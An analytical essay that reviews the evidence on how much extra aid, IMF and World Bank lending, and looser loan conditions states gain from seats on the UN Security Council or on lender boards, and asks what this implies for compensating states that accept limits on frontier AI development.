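# What a seat in an international body is worth in money, and what that implies for pricing AI restraint

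## The seats, the money and the question about AI restraint

A seat premium is the extra aid, extra loans or better loan terms that a state gets because it holds a seat in an international body. Researchers have looked for such premiums mainly in three bodies: the United Nations Security Council, which decides on sanctions and the use of force; the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble; and the World Bank, which lends to poorer governments for development. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) gives the best-known estimate, that US aid to a developing country rises by 59 percent when the country joins the Council.

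The premium bears on how states might be compensated for AI restraint, meaning an agreement not to develop frontier AI (the most capable models) or to limit its development. Governments and researchers have proposed international bodies to govern frontier AI, and any such arrangement would probably ask some states for restraint. Those states may want payment for what they give up. Could a seat in the governing body replace part of the money, and how much? A seat is one form of institutional voice, a formal part in a body's decisions; a vote or a share of votes is another. Some small states already want a voice on AI. Trinidad and Tobago, which won a Security Council seat in June 2026, campaigned for AI rules to which all states, including small islands, would contribute, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026).

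Answering the question requires an exchange rate, meaning the amount of money that a state, or the states that pay it, would treat as equal to a given amount of institutional voice. Suppose a government would accept restraint for $100 million a year, and a seat would bring it $30 million a year in extra aid. It might then settle for the seat and $70 million a year. This subtraction works only if other governments will pay for something the seat-holder can offer. In existing bodies, that depends heavily on the rules, which determine what a seat-holder has to offer.

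### The Security Council

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently. The General Assembly, in which every UN state has a vote, elects the other ten, the temporary members, for two-year terms, five of them each year. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, a retiring temporary member cannot stand again immediately. Each member has one vote, and a resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine. Any permanent member can veto it. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of at least four temporary members. These votes can matter a lot because the Council's decisions can bind every UN member, while General Assembly resolutions generally cannot.

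By one measure, a temporary member still has almost no voting power. The Shapley-Shubik index assumes that the fifteen members line up in random order to support a resolution, and it gives each member the share of orders in which that member turns a failing resolution into a passing one. A temporary member does so only if all five permanent members and exactly three other temporary members are ahead of it, which happens in about 0.19 percent of orders. Each permanent member does so in 19.6 percent. Kuziemko and Werker take these figures from a 1996 calculation by O'Neill and list them among the reasons to doubt that anyone would bother to pay a temporary member.

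The index leaves out much of the politics. It treats every order as equally likely, while a real sponsor often knows which eight votes it has and needs just one more. Sponsors may also want more than nine votes. Luongo (2025) notes in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board* that the Council works on a norm of unanimity, although its formal rules do not require it, and a sponsor that wants every vote has a reason to court every member. Temporary members also take turns as president of the Council, which gives them some control over the agenda and the order of votes on amendments.

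To win a seat, a state usually seeks its regional group's backing and then needs two-thirds of the votes in a secret Assembly ballot, or 129 if all 193 states vote. Africa has three of the ten seats, Eastern Europe has one, and the Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Western group have two each. Small states can win. In June 2026 Kyrgyzstan, which had never served, beat the Philippines by 142 votes to 49 in the fourth round, while Germany lost with 104 votes in the first, according to Global Issues' *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026). But regional powers such as Brazil serve more often than states such as Laos or Paraguay, which makes the premium harder to measure.

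### The boards of the IMF and the World Bank

At the IMF and the World Bank, states that contribute more money get more votes. Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus further votes that depend on its quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy. The quota also determines how much the state pays in and, with exceptions, how much it can borrow, according to *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance*, a guide by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for reform of both institutions.

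The 25 directors on the IMF's Executive Board run its daily business and approve its loans. Seven states each have their own director. The others are grouped into constituencies, each of which shares one director who casts the whole group's votes. In April 2025, the United States had 16.49 percent of the votes, while a constituency of 17 African states, including Burundi and Uganda, had 1.40 percent between them (IMF, 2025). Kyrgyzstan, which from January 2027 will have one of fifteen equal votes on the Security Council, had 0.06 percent at the IMF and shared a director with nine other states, including Switzerland and Poland.

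Each constituency decides how to fill its seat. In some, one state always supplies the director. In others, a few members take turns, and in two African constituencies all members do. So a state can belong to a constituency for decades without holding its seat. In his study of the two African constituencies, Luongo counts a state as holding the seat when the director or the director's alternate comes from it.

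Formal votes on the IMF's board are rare. In 1946 the directors gave their chair the job of finding the "sense of the meeting", which the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017) defines as a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry it if the board voted. Voting weights therefore matter even without a formal vote. Some scholars argue that this custom disguises American dominance, while Luongo argues that it gives small states something to bargain with, because a director who dissents can damage the IMF's standing. The board almost always approves the loan programmes that reach it, so a director who wants to change a loan has to do so while IMF staff are still negotiating with the borrower.

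The World Bank's board also has 25 directors, weighted votes and constituencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026), decisions are made by vote, with half of the voting power enough to approve a project and 85 percent needed to amend the founding articles. The United States has 15.98 percent in the Bank's main lending arm, so it can block such amendments alone. Basic votes, which are equal for all members, make up only 5.5 percent of the total, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025).

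The Bank does most of its business through two lending arms. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) borrows from investors, who trust it because member governments back its debts, and lends at close to market rates, mostly to middle-income states. The International Development Association (IDA) gives cheap loans and grants to the poorest states, generally those with a national income below $1,365 per person. It depends on donor governments, which meet every three years to replenish its funds. In the year to June 2026, the IBRD committed $50 billion to 147 projects and IDA committed $40 billion to 237.

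A seat on the Security Council and a seat on the board of the IMF or the World Bank would bring in money by different routes. The Council has no aid budget, so any premium has to come from outsiders who want a member's vote or goodwill. Giving a state money or favours in exchange for its support in an international body is called vote buying. The IMF and the World Bank have their own funds, and a director can press for a better deal for the home country. A body that governed AI could resemble either kind of institution. If it made binding decisions but had no funds to hand out, the evidence from the Council would be the better guide.

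### Grants, loans and conditions

A dollar of extra "aid" may be a grant, a cheap loan or a loan near market rates. A grant is worth its full amount. A cheap loan is partly a gift, and economists call the gift part its grant element. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for one year at 2 percent when it would have to pay 10 percent elsewhere. It repays $102 million instead of $110 million. The $8 million saving is worth about $7.3 million on the day of the loan, so the grant element is roughly 7 percent. It would be far larger if the same gap in interest lasted thirty years. A loan near market rates has a small grant element, though it may still matter a great deal to a government with few other lenders.

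A seat can also change the terms of a loan without changing its size. The IMF pays out its loans in instalments, after checking that the government has made the policy changes it promised. These requirements are called conditionality. Softer conditions leave a government freer, but they have no price, and governments may not always want fewer conditions. Some leaders may welcome a condition because it lets them blame the IMF for an unpopular reform they wanted anyway.

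The studies measure benefits differently. Kuziemko and Werker add together US economic and military grants and loans, so a loan counts as much as a grant of the same size. Their US figures record money the government has authorised, while their UN figures record money agencies have paid out, sometimes a year later. Luongo counts the number of IMF conditions. A percentage rise in aid and a change in the number of conditions must both be converted into dollars before they can be added together.

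### Separating the seat from the state that holds it

States that win seats already differ from other states, often in ways that also bring them money, so comparing the two groups produces selection bias. An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Over ten years, country A, a regional power, serves three two-year terms on the Security Council, and country B, a small state, serves one. A seat raises aid by exactly 10 percent for both countries.

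| | Years with a seat | Aid in those years | Years without a seat | Aid in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6 | $110m a year | 4 | $100m a year |
| Country B | 2 | $22m a year | 8 | $20m a year |
| Average | | $88m a year | | $46.7m a year |

Pooling the two countries makes aid look 89 percent higher in years with a seat, but the true premium is 10 percent. Most of the gap arises because A gets more aid than the other country in every year and also holds a seat more often.

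The usual remedy is to compare each country with itself over time. Kuziemko and Werker do this with an equation which, in simplified form, reads:

ln(aid) = b × seat + country effect + year effect + other factors + error

The variable "seat" is 1 when the country is on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect, or country fixed effect, is a separate constant for each country that captures its permanent features, such as its location or its old ties to Washington. The year effect captures changes that affect every country, such as a cut in the whole US aid budget. The coefficient b is then the average change in a country's own aid when it takes a seat. Because the equation uses logarithms, aid is e^b times as large with a seat as without one.

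Their data on US aid cover developing countries from 1946 to 2001, with 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year. Without any corrections, b is 1.527, which would make aid 4.6 times as large for a country with a seat. Correcting for country effects, year effects and regional trends lowers b to 0.466, which gives the 59 percent increase.

Fixed effects cannot correct for changes within a country during the period studied. Suppose a new government takes office in B at the start of year 6 and courts both donors and diplomats. B's ordinary aid doubles from $20 million to $40 million, and the same diplomacy wins it a seat for years 7 and 8, when it gets $44 million. In its eight other years B averages $27.5 million. Comparing B with itself now gives a premium of 60 percent, although the true premium is still 10 percent.

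The ban on immediate re-election helps somewhat, because B loses its seat on a fixed date however it won it. If aid falls back soon afterwards, a lasting rise in B's standing is a poor explanation for the money. Directors at the IMF and the World Bank face no such general rule, which makes the boards harder to study. Luongo names three ways selection could inflate the apparent benefit of an IMF seat. Governments that handle the IMF skilfully may also be good at getting seats, governments that expect a crisis may try harder for one, and powerful states may press constituencies to choose a cooperative director.

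Luongo therefore uses only the two African constituencies whose members take the seat in an order they fix well in advance. A government that gets the seat because its turn has come did not get it through skill or foresight. This is also closer to the AI case, where a treaty might assign a seat to a state that never campaigned for one. Luongo checked whether the order holds. The time since a country last held the seat and the other rotation variables explained much of who came next, and the political and economic variables alone explained essentially nothing. However, countries with fast growth and weak state capacity were somewhat more likely to get a seat, and the IMF officials he interviewed knew of no manipulation but could not rule it out.

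Researchers have used rotation on the Security Council in a similar way, since Africa's regions rotate their candidates, but that rotation is looser. Nigeria returned after only two years away, South Africa served three terms between 2007 and 2020, and Kenya had to beat Djibouti in a contested vote in 2020. A study that treated every African seat as assigned by rotation would reintroduce some of the selection bias.

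## How much more aid Security Council members receive

Vreeland and Dreher's *The Political Economy of the United Nations Security Council* (2014) starts from the point that a donor and a temporary member can both gain from trading aid for a vote, because they value the two differently. The US government cares a lot about Council decisions on Iraq or North Korea, and the aid that might sway a small member is a tiny part of the US budget. The government of a poor country may have no firm view on a war in another region, and it has urgent uses for the money. Vreeland and Dreher give the example of Zimbabwe, where hunger and a failing economy matter more to the government than a voice on global security.

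If governments make such trades, a country's aid should rise when it joins the Council, rise further when the Council has something important to decide, and fall back when its term ends. Kuziemko and Werker looked for this pattern in US and UN aid.

### US aid, 1946 to 2001

Their sample of developing countries took in the UN members that the World Bank did not class as high-income in 2003, except China, which holds a permanent seat. They measured aid in 1996 dollars, and their full equation is:

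ln(Aidᵢₜ) = α + β·SCMemberᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + Wᵣₜ + ηₜ + μᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here i stands for the country, r for its region and t for the year. SCMember is the seat variable, β its coefficient, η and μ the year and country effects, ε the error and α a constant. X is a set of country characteristics that change over time: whether the country is fighting a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths, how democratic it is on a scale from −10 to 10 and, in some versions, its income per person. W is a separate curve over time for each region, which allows aid to sub-Saharan Africa, for instance, to rise and fall differently from aid to other regions. Egypt also has its own trend, because US aid to it jumped after the Camp David accord.

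The 59 percent comes from a version without X. To test whether the premium depends on how much the Council matters in a given year, Kuziemko and Werker counted the *New York Times* articles that contained both "United Nations" and "Security Council". They sorted the years into three roughly equal groups by that count and estimated a separate β for each. In the quietest years, members got about the same US aid as they would have without a seat. In the middle group they got 54 percent more, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. In the busiest years they got 169 percent more.

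The busy-year result is less vulnerable to selection bias than the 59 percent, because governments campaign for seats years in advance and cannot know what the Council will be dealing with when they arrive. Angola and Cameroon, for example, could not have known that they would be members when the United States sought support for invading Iraq in 2003. The result also holds when Kuziemko and Werker replace the newspaper count with a list of years containing major crises, such as the Korean War in 1950 and the Gulf War in 1991. It weakens when they control for income per person, which shrinks the sample by more than a quarter. The busy-year premium drops to 110 percent and the quiet-year estimate rises from nothing to 40 percent, although neither is precise.

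Sixteen of the 23 busy years fall before 1970. The large premium therefore describes the early Cold War more than the recent past.

They also followed aid year by year around each term:

| Year | Coefficient | Change in US aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −0.045 | −4% |
| Year of election | 0.420 | +52% |
| First year on the Council | 0.440 | +55% |
| Second year on the Council | 0.715 | +104% |
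| First year after the term | 0.202 | +22% |
| Second year after the term | 0.150 | +16% |

The early rise makes sense because the figures record authorised money, and donors know who will sit on the Council some months before the term starts. The later decline is less certain than the table suggests, because the margins of error for the two later years are so wide that aid might have stayed well above its old level. Pooling the years gives a clearer result. Aid was about 73 percent above its baseline in the election year and the two years of service, compared with 5 percent in the surrounding years, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

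### Testing the 59 percent

The 59 percent estimate comes from a coefficient of 0.466 with a standard error of 0.239, which is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to an increase of about 155 percent.

The treatment of years without aid is a bigger problem. Zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker count a year without US aid as a year with $1. A country whose aid goes from nothing to $1 million then moves 13.8 points up the log scale, while one whose aid goes from $50 million to $100 million moves 0.69. One newcomer to US aid therefore counts for as much as twenty countries whose aid doubles. The appendix to their paper gives the estimates under other treatments, and the busy-year coefficient drops from 0.99 to 0.34 when they leave out the years without aid:

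| Treatment of years without US aid | Quiet years | Middle years | Busy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as $1 | +3% | +61% | +170% |
| Counted as about $22,000 | −28% | +32% | +86% |
| Marked with a separate variable | −38% | +22% | +58% |
| Left out | −41% | +33% | +40% |

Kuziemko and Werker conclude that the zeros are not driving their results. That is right about the difference between busy and quiet years, which is between 0.86 and 0.96 on the log scale in every row. It is much harder to defend for the premium as a whole. Although they give no all-years figure for the alternative treatments, averaging the three coefficients in each row gives a rough one. The average is 0.50 in the top row, close to the published 0.466, but 0.03, or about 3 percent, in the bottom row. Among countries that were getting US aid, then, losses in quiet years roughly offset the gains in busier ones.

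Vote trading can explain why a seat brings no extra aid in a quiet year, but not why it would cut a country's US aid by 41 percent, an estimate that is significant at the 1 percent level. Perhaps the countries that served in quiet years happened to have unusually poor relations with Washington for unrelated reasons. If so, similar coincidences could have inflated the estimates for busy years.

Leaving out the zeros also removes part of the real premium, because the seat may bring some countries US aid for the first time. In an October 2004 draft, Kuziemko and Werker found that members were more likely to receive some US economic aid in busy years than in ordinary ones. So the 40 percent estimate is probably too low for busy years as a group, and the 170 percent estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of $1.

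The draft also separates economic from military aid, which the published paper adds together. The results for economic aid match the theory. A seat made almost no difference in an average year, raised economic aid by 77 percent in a year with heavy news coverage, and made no clear difference after the term ended. Military aid roughly doubled for members regardless of news coverage, and two years after the term it was still about twice its usual level. Kuziemko and Werker were unsure why. Washington might reward members with long military aid packages, or governments that suited American interests might have been more likely to win both seats and weapons. If the second explanation is right, part of the 59 percent increase is selection bias.

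### From percentages to dollars

Kuziemko and Werker estimate that a typical developing country gains $16 million a year in US aid and $1 million in UN aid from a seat, rising to $45 million and $8 million in busy years. The figures are in 1996 dollars for US aid and 1995 dollars for UN aid, and US prices have roughly doubled since.

The US sums match the percentages applied to the sample average of $26.45 million per country per year. A 59 percent rise is about $16 million, and the 169 percent rise in a busy year is about $45 million. But the standard deviation of US aid is $127 million, nearly five times the average, because a few countries received very large amounts. A government that normally gets $5 million a year would gain about $3 million from a 59 percent rise and $8.5 million in a busy year. With the 40 percent estimate, its busy-year gain would be $2 million.

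The gains also seem to go mostly to countries that receive little aid, where a large percentage increase is a small sum. In the 2004 draft, a member with about a million people, like Swaziland (now Eswatini), got 210 percent more economic aid in a major crisis year, while one with about 35 million, like Tanzania, got nothing extra. Strongly autocratic members gained 213 percent and fairly democratic ones 11 percent. Kuziemko and Werker suggest that small states and dictatorships are cheaper to win over because the money is shared among fewer people or a narrow elite, but they warn against reading these differences as causal. If the differences hold, multiplying a single percentage by the average aid budget overstates the dollar gain, because populous countries such as Egypt were among the largest recipients.

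### The UN and UNICEF

Kuziemko and Werker applied the same equation to UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. The average premium was 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of -9 to 28 percent, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In busy years the premium was 53 percent and statistically significant. The increase came later than in the US figures and lasted into the year after the term, as one would expect from data on money paid out.

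Kuziemko and Werker broke down the total for the five largest agencies to find out who might be steering this money. They found a significant rise only at UNICEF, the children's fund, where members received 63 percent more in busy years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and the agency consulted the US State Department on some of its policies. They infer that Washington used UNICEF as a second channel for rewarding members.

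The evidence that UNICEF accounts for most of the UN premium is thin. There are fifteen estimated coefficients, one for each agency in each type of year, and only one is significant, which is close to what chance would produce. The dollar amounts also fit poorly. UNICEF gave the average country about $2 million a year, so a 63 percent increase is $1.2 million, a small part of the $8 million that members supposedly gained from the UN in busy years. The same calculation for all five agencies together gives about $2 million. UNICEF may well have been a channel for American influence, but its aid is too small to explain most of the premium.

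### Attention, rising influence or votes

Members could receive more aid without trading anything for it. Membership might draw attention to a country's needs, and donors might respond out of generosity. Or a country might be gaining influence in general, which would win it both a seat and more aid.

Kuziemko and Werker answer the point about influence by noting that aid was no higher than usual in the year before election and fell back soon after the term ended. They argue that the quick fall also counts against the attention theory, since donors who had learned of a country's poverty would presumably still know about it two years later.

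Attention is harder to rule out than influence as an explanation for the extra aid. Officials and journalists may notice a country while it sits on the Council and forget it afterwards, and they would notice it most when the Council is in the news. Aid would then follow almost exactly the pattern that vote trading predicts, so separating the two explanations requires knowing how members voted.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, recorded 36,550 votes on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015, including vetoed drafts and drafts that fell short of a majority. Using aid data from 1960 onwards, they compared US development aid to members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year with aid to members that broke with it at least once. They used country and year effects like those in the earlier study.

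Members that always voted with the United States received 42 percent more aid than in their years off the Council. Members that broke with it received about 1 percent more, an increase indistinguishable from zero. The 42 percent increase falls to 33 percent after correcting for how closely each country had voted with the United States in the General Assembly the year before. Loans from the IMF and the World Bank show a broadly similar split. A dissenting member gets at least as much attention as a loyal one, so attention alone cannot explain the difference.

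Voting records still do not establish cause and effect. A new government that wants better relations with Washington might vote with it and receive more aid for reasons unrelated to the Council, and the previous year's General Assembly votes would not fully reflect the change. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden factors, especially for voting. Jordan is one of their examples of a friendly state that the United States rewarded. Its US aid more than doubled when it joined the Council in 2014, but refugees from Syria were also arriving in large numbers, and the US government gave that as the reason for the increase.

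In Dreher and colleagues' data, the average premium for all members, loyal or not, is 18 percent. Like the 59 percent, it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Some of the gap between the two figures probably comes from the handling of zeros. Dreher and colleagues measure aid in millions of dollars and add one before taking logarithms, so a country that goes from nothing to $1 million moves up 0.69 points, instead of the 13.8 it would move if aid were measured in dollars. They also leave out military aid and cover later years.

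### Paying for a vote that rarely decides anything

O'Neill's Shapley-Shubik calculation gives temporary members about 0.19 percent of the voting power each, which suggests that no donor should pay for one of their votes. The voting record also seems to give donors little reason to pay. Vreeland and Dreher counted 1,517 resolutions that the Council passed between 1966 and 2006, with an average of 14.3 votes in favour. Only three passed with exactly nine, the number at which losing one vote would have defeated the resolution, and the United States abstained on all three.

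Vreeland and Dreher argue that donors are buying legitimacy. The Council's approval persuades other governments, and voters in the donor's own country, that a war or sanctions are justified. The votes are partly symbolic, since each temporary member holds its region's seat and its vote signals the region's consent. They also carry information, because members see sensitive documents and join private discussions. When a government that usually opposes the use of force votes yes, outsiders can infer that the case is probably good. Either effect makes a tenth or fifteenth vote worth something, even though the resolution would pass without it.

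The best example is Yemen in 1990. The United States wanted the Council to authorise force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait, and Yemen was the Arab member whose support would have mattered most. When Yemen threatened to vote against the resolution, US Secretary of State James Baker said "this will be the most expensive no vote they have ever cast". Yemen voted no, and the resolution still passed with twelve votes. The United States then cut off all $70 million of its aid to Yemen.

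In 2003, US officials also lobbied six undecided Security Council members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) to support a resolution on Iraq, and reportedly promised some of them aid. France, Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution, in which case the extra votes would have had no formal effect. The lobbying makes sense if nine votes and a veto would have looked better to the public than a plain defeat. Dreher and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mikulaschek that found that unanimous resolutions raise American support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

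The legitimacy argument convincingly explains why a US president might want extra votes. It is less useful for predicting how much the president would pay, since the price would depend on the issue, the region and public opinion at home. The large majorities also have other possible explanations. Donors may buy a few spare votes as insurance against a last-minute defection. Sponsors may also put forward only the drafts that members already support, as Kuziemko and Werker point out, in which case a unanimous vote need not have involved any payment. Yemen is better evidence than the averages because the United States accepted visible diplomatic damage to punish a vote it did not need.

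### Replications and other donors

*Foreign aid funnel?*, an article in *Research & Politics*, tests whether the statistical method itself produces false positives. It reruns analyses from Vreeland and Dreher's book after repeatedly shuffling the timing of countries' terms, within limits that keep each invented history plausible. If the real estimate of the premium looks ordinary beside the estimates from the shuffled histories, the apparent premium could easily be noise. This kind of test has exposed many false findings in other fields, but here it largely confirmed the original results. It cannot remove selection bias, however. If countries tend to win seats when their standing is rising, the real terms will stand out from the shuffled ones even if the seat itself brings no extra aid.

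Evidence on donors other than the United States is patchier. In their 2004 draft, Kuziemko and Werker found that German aid to a member doubled in a year with heavy news coverage, an average gain of $16 million. French and Japanese aid did not respond, and British aid to members was, if anything, lower. They suggested that France and Britain, which have permanent seats and usually shared American aims, were happy to let the United States pay. That explanation does not fit Japan, which has no permanent seat and might want friends on the Council. When they instead counted articles that also mentioned the Pacific or Korea, they still found no effect on Japanese aid.

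Vreeland and Dreher, by contrast, say that Japan, the United States and Germany all reward members. Both teams therefore support the German result, while the Japanese one depends on which team's method one accepts.

### The aid cuts since 2025

All these estimates come from a period when the United States had a large aid programme. In fiscal 2025 US foreign aid fell by more than $24 billion to $47.3 billion, its lowest level in over two decades after inflation, according to DeSilver's *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* (2026), published by the Pew Research Center. The drop was steeper over the calendar year 2025, when US funding fell by 56.9 percent after the Trump administration closed USAID, the main US aid agency, according to *Rivojlanayotgan mamlakatlarga xalqaro yordam rekord darajada kamaydi* (2026), a report by Uzbekistan's news agency UZA that draws on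 the Polish think tank PISM. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut their aid budgets, and total aid to developing countries fell by 23.1 percent to $174 billion. Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026), in *Aid is shrinking*, cite a projection of a further 6.9 percent fall in 2026.

The 2025 budget is still more than enough to pay for votes. If all ten temporary members were developing countries and each received Kuziemko and Werker's $16 million, or about $33 million in today's prices, the total would be around $330 million a year, less than 1 percent of the budget. At the busy-year figure of $45 million, also adjusted for inflation, the total would be about 2 percent.

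How the cuts affect the premium depends on how donors set it. The equations treat it as a percentage of a country's usual aid, so if that aid halved, the premium would halve too. If donors are instead paying for a country's vote, the premium should follow the value of the vote, and a smaller budget would change it little. The published estimates don't show which is the case, because no comparable cut happened in the years they cover.

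The cuts weaken threats more clearly than they weaken rewards. In 2017, after Council members backed a resolution criticising US recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against the United States. A government that has already lost its US aid can't be threatened this way. Rewards may also be harder to arrange quickly without USAID, since Kuziemko and Werker's account depends on the administration being able to move money at short notice.

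The political climate may now be more favorable to trading aid for votes. According to UZA, Western governments increasingly use aid to advance their own economic and strategic interests, and loans are gradually replacing grants. The shift to loans means a premium may be worth less than its face value. China, India, Turkey and the Arab states may also gain influence as Western donors withdraw. If several of them court the same member, more donors could be competing for its vote than when the United States was by far the largest donor.

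## Loans and softer terms in return for Security Council votes

The premium in US aid leaves out any money that reached Council members by other routes. In November 1990 the United States needed China not to veto a resolution authorising force against Iraq. China let it pass, and Henry Gonzalez, a member of the US House of Representatives, later told the House that the administration had "unblocked" a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the vote. Dreher and colleagues' study of Council votes cites the loan as a case in which Washington appears to have paid with an international lender's money. China is a permanent member, but the World Bank and the IMF do far more of their business with the kind of poorer state that wins a temporary seat.

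### Why a donor might pay through a lender

Aid from one government to another is openly linked to the donor, and both sides may want to hide that link. A US president who sends money to an unfriendly government is easy for opponents in Congress to attack. A government that usually criticises Washington looks bought if it suddenly takes US aid and votes with the United States. An IMF loan attracts less suspicion, because staff negotiate it, a board approves it, and few voters know how the process works. The economist Roland Vaubel argued in the 1980s that governments use international organisations for such "dirty work", and Dreher and colleagues call their own argument the dirty-work hypothesis.

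Western support for Russia in the 1990s shows how a donor can switch from direct aid to IMF loans, although the aim was to prop up Boris Yeltsin's government, not to win a Council vote. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the vote study, reports that the United States gave Russia $2.5 billion in aid in 1994. Aid was then criticized in Washington and fell to about half a billion dollars a year between 1996 and 1998. Meanwhile, the IMF approved a $6 billion loan in 1995, raised it to more than $10 billion the next year and agreed to $18 billion in 1998, with President Clinton's public support.

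Lending through the IMF gives the United States more than political cover. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, point out that the IMF's board must approve each instalment of a loan. A government that votes against US wishes in the second year of its term could therefore still lose later instalments. The method is also cheap. If the United States supplies about a sixth of the IMF's funds, a $100 million loan ties up some $17 million of US money, which the borrower has to repay.

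Paying through the IMF and World Bank also has drawbacks. The United States has to bring along other large shareholders, who may disagree with it about the resolution. Repeated interference would also ruin the reputation for neutrality that makes the IMF useful as cover. Dreher and colleagues therefore expect Washington to use the lenders sparingly, for recipients it cannot easily pay in the open. This makes their hypothesis harder to refute, because most IMF and World Bank lending could look apolitical even if the hypothesis were true. But it is still testable, because it predicts which Council members should get aid and which should get loans.

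### How a shareholder with a sixth of the votes gets its way

The United States has about 16 percent of the votes at both the IMF and the World Bank, and no single state can veto an ordinary loan. Most US influence comes before the board meets. Staff can guess which proposals the US director would resist and tend to avoid them. US officials also take part in the important discussions, which is easier because both lenders are based in Washington.

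*The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, uses a mathematical model to show that staff who care nothing for US foreign policy may still go along with it. In the model, staff want the board to approve as many projects as possible. Each project has some development value, which the ordinary members care about, and may have some political value for the dominant state. Staff estimate the development value and report it to the board. If their estimates are unreliable, ordinary members hesitate to approve a project on the staff's word alone, so staff also need the dominant state's support. They then put forward some mediocre projects that the dominant state wants for political reasons. If the estimates are reliable, the ordinary members usually follow them, and the dominant state's votes matter less.

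The dominant state may leave an organisation that never does it a favour, and take its money with it. Malis and colleagues conclude that ordinary members do better by giving it a large share of the votes, up to a point, and tolerating some political projects. A loan to a Security Council member could be one of these projects. If so, the lender's staff could have made it without being ordered to, leaving no order for researchers to find in the archives.

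Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, doubt that the United States dominates the IMF to this extent. Researchers usually measure a borrower's closeness to Washington by how similarly the two vote in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers found almost no correlation between this measure and either the size or the conditions of IMF loans from 1981 to 2017. They also measured closeness by shared treaties and by shared membership of international organisations. In some of these tests, countries further from the United States were more likely to get a programme. Average closeness to the IMF's five largest shareholders often explained lending just as well as closeness to the United States alone.

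The weak correlations prove little, because they ignore the borrowers' economic circumstances. The change of sign under other measures is stronger evidence against the idea that Washington rewards its friends through the IMF. The Council premium could still be real, because all five large shareholders may want a country on their side while it holds its temporary seat, and a loan could be a joint payment by them.

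### More programmes and projects of the usual size

Dreher and colleagues tested for a premium at the IMF using annual data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, a total of 7,146 observations. Temporary Council members were in an IMF programme in 34 percent of years, against 28 percent for other countries. Among low- and middle-income countries the gap was more than ten percentage points. Correcting for each country's permanent features cut the overall gap from 6 points to 4.2, which was still significant at the 5 percent level. The gap remained significant after corrections for debt payments, investment, income and past borrowing, although missing data left only 1,143 observations in the version with the most corrections.

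The pattern broadly fits vote trading. The gap appears in Africa, Asia and Latin America but not among rich countries, which stopped borrowing from the IMF in the 1970s. During the Cold War it appears only among countries outside the two main alliances, whose votes were the most open to persuasion. It does not appear in the Middle East and North Africa. Dreher and colleagues suggest this is because those countries' votes on Israel would have cost too much to buy, a plausible explanation but one they offered after seeing the result.

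The premium in US aid was larger in years when the Council was in the news, but the IMF premium was not. Dreher and colleagues argue that shareholders want members in their debt before an important vote comes up, so they make the loan early instead of waiting for a crisis. Consistent with this, when Dreher and colleagues followed members year by year, only the first year of a term had a statistically significant effect. Still, a premium that doesn't vary with the Council's importance is weaker evidence of vote buying than one that rises with it.

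Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2006), in *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?*, an earlier version of the study with a slightly different sample, give the rates around each term:

| | Share in an IMF programme | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the term | 31% | 245 |
| First year on the Council | 33% | 246 |
| Second year on the Council | 33% | 231 |
| Year after the term | 30% | 240 |
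| All other years | 26% | 6,642 |

Most of the gap is already there in the year before the term. Members do slightly better during the term than just before and just after it, but a difference of two or three points between groups this small could easily be chance. Vote trading could explain the pattern, because the Assembly elects members in the autumn before they take their seats and IMF programmes often run for several years. A spell of economic trouble that happened to overlap with the term could also explain it, and these figures can't show which explanation is right.

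Neither version found any effect on the size of the loan. Dreher and colleagues suggest that the IMF's rules constrain its large shareholders, who may be able to get a programme approved but not to make the loan larger. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found the same pattern at the World Bank. In data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, Council members received more projects than other countries, but not larger loans.

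### Fewer conditions

A government that borrows from the IMF may care as much about the conditions as about the money. The IMF used to keep these conditions secret for years, and the first estimate of how Council membership affects them rested on 206 letters from only 38 governments, written between 1997 and 2003. Council members had about 17 conditions each and other countries 21. The IMF later gave researchers access to its internal database, which *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) used to study 314 programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008.

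Dreher and colleagues calculated the average number of conditions that the IMF checked per quarter of a programme. They counted a country as a Security Council member from the year of its election. Members averaged 6.6 conditions and other countries 8.3. After correcting for country effects, economic circumstances, US aid and the size of the loan, they estimated that membership reduced the number of conditions by about 30 percent. The correction for US aid and loan size matters because a member with extra aid might borrow less from the IMF and therefore face fewer conditions.

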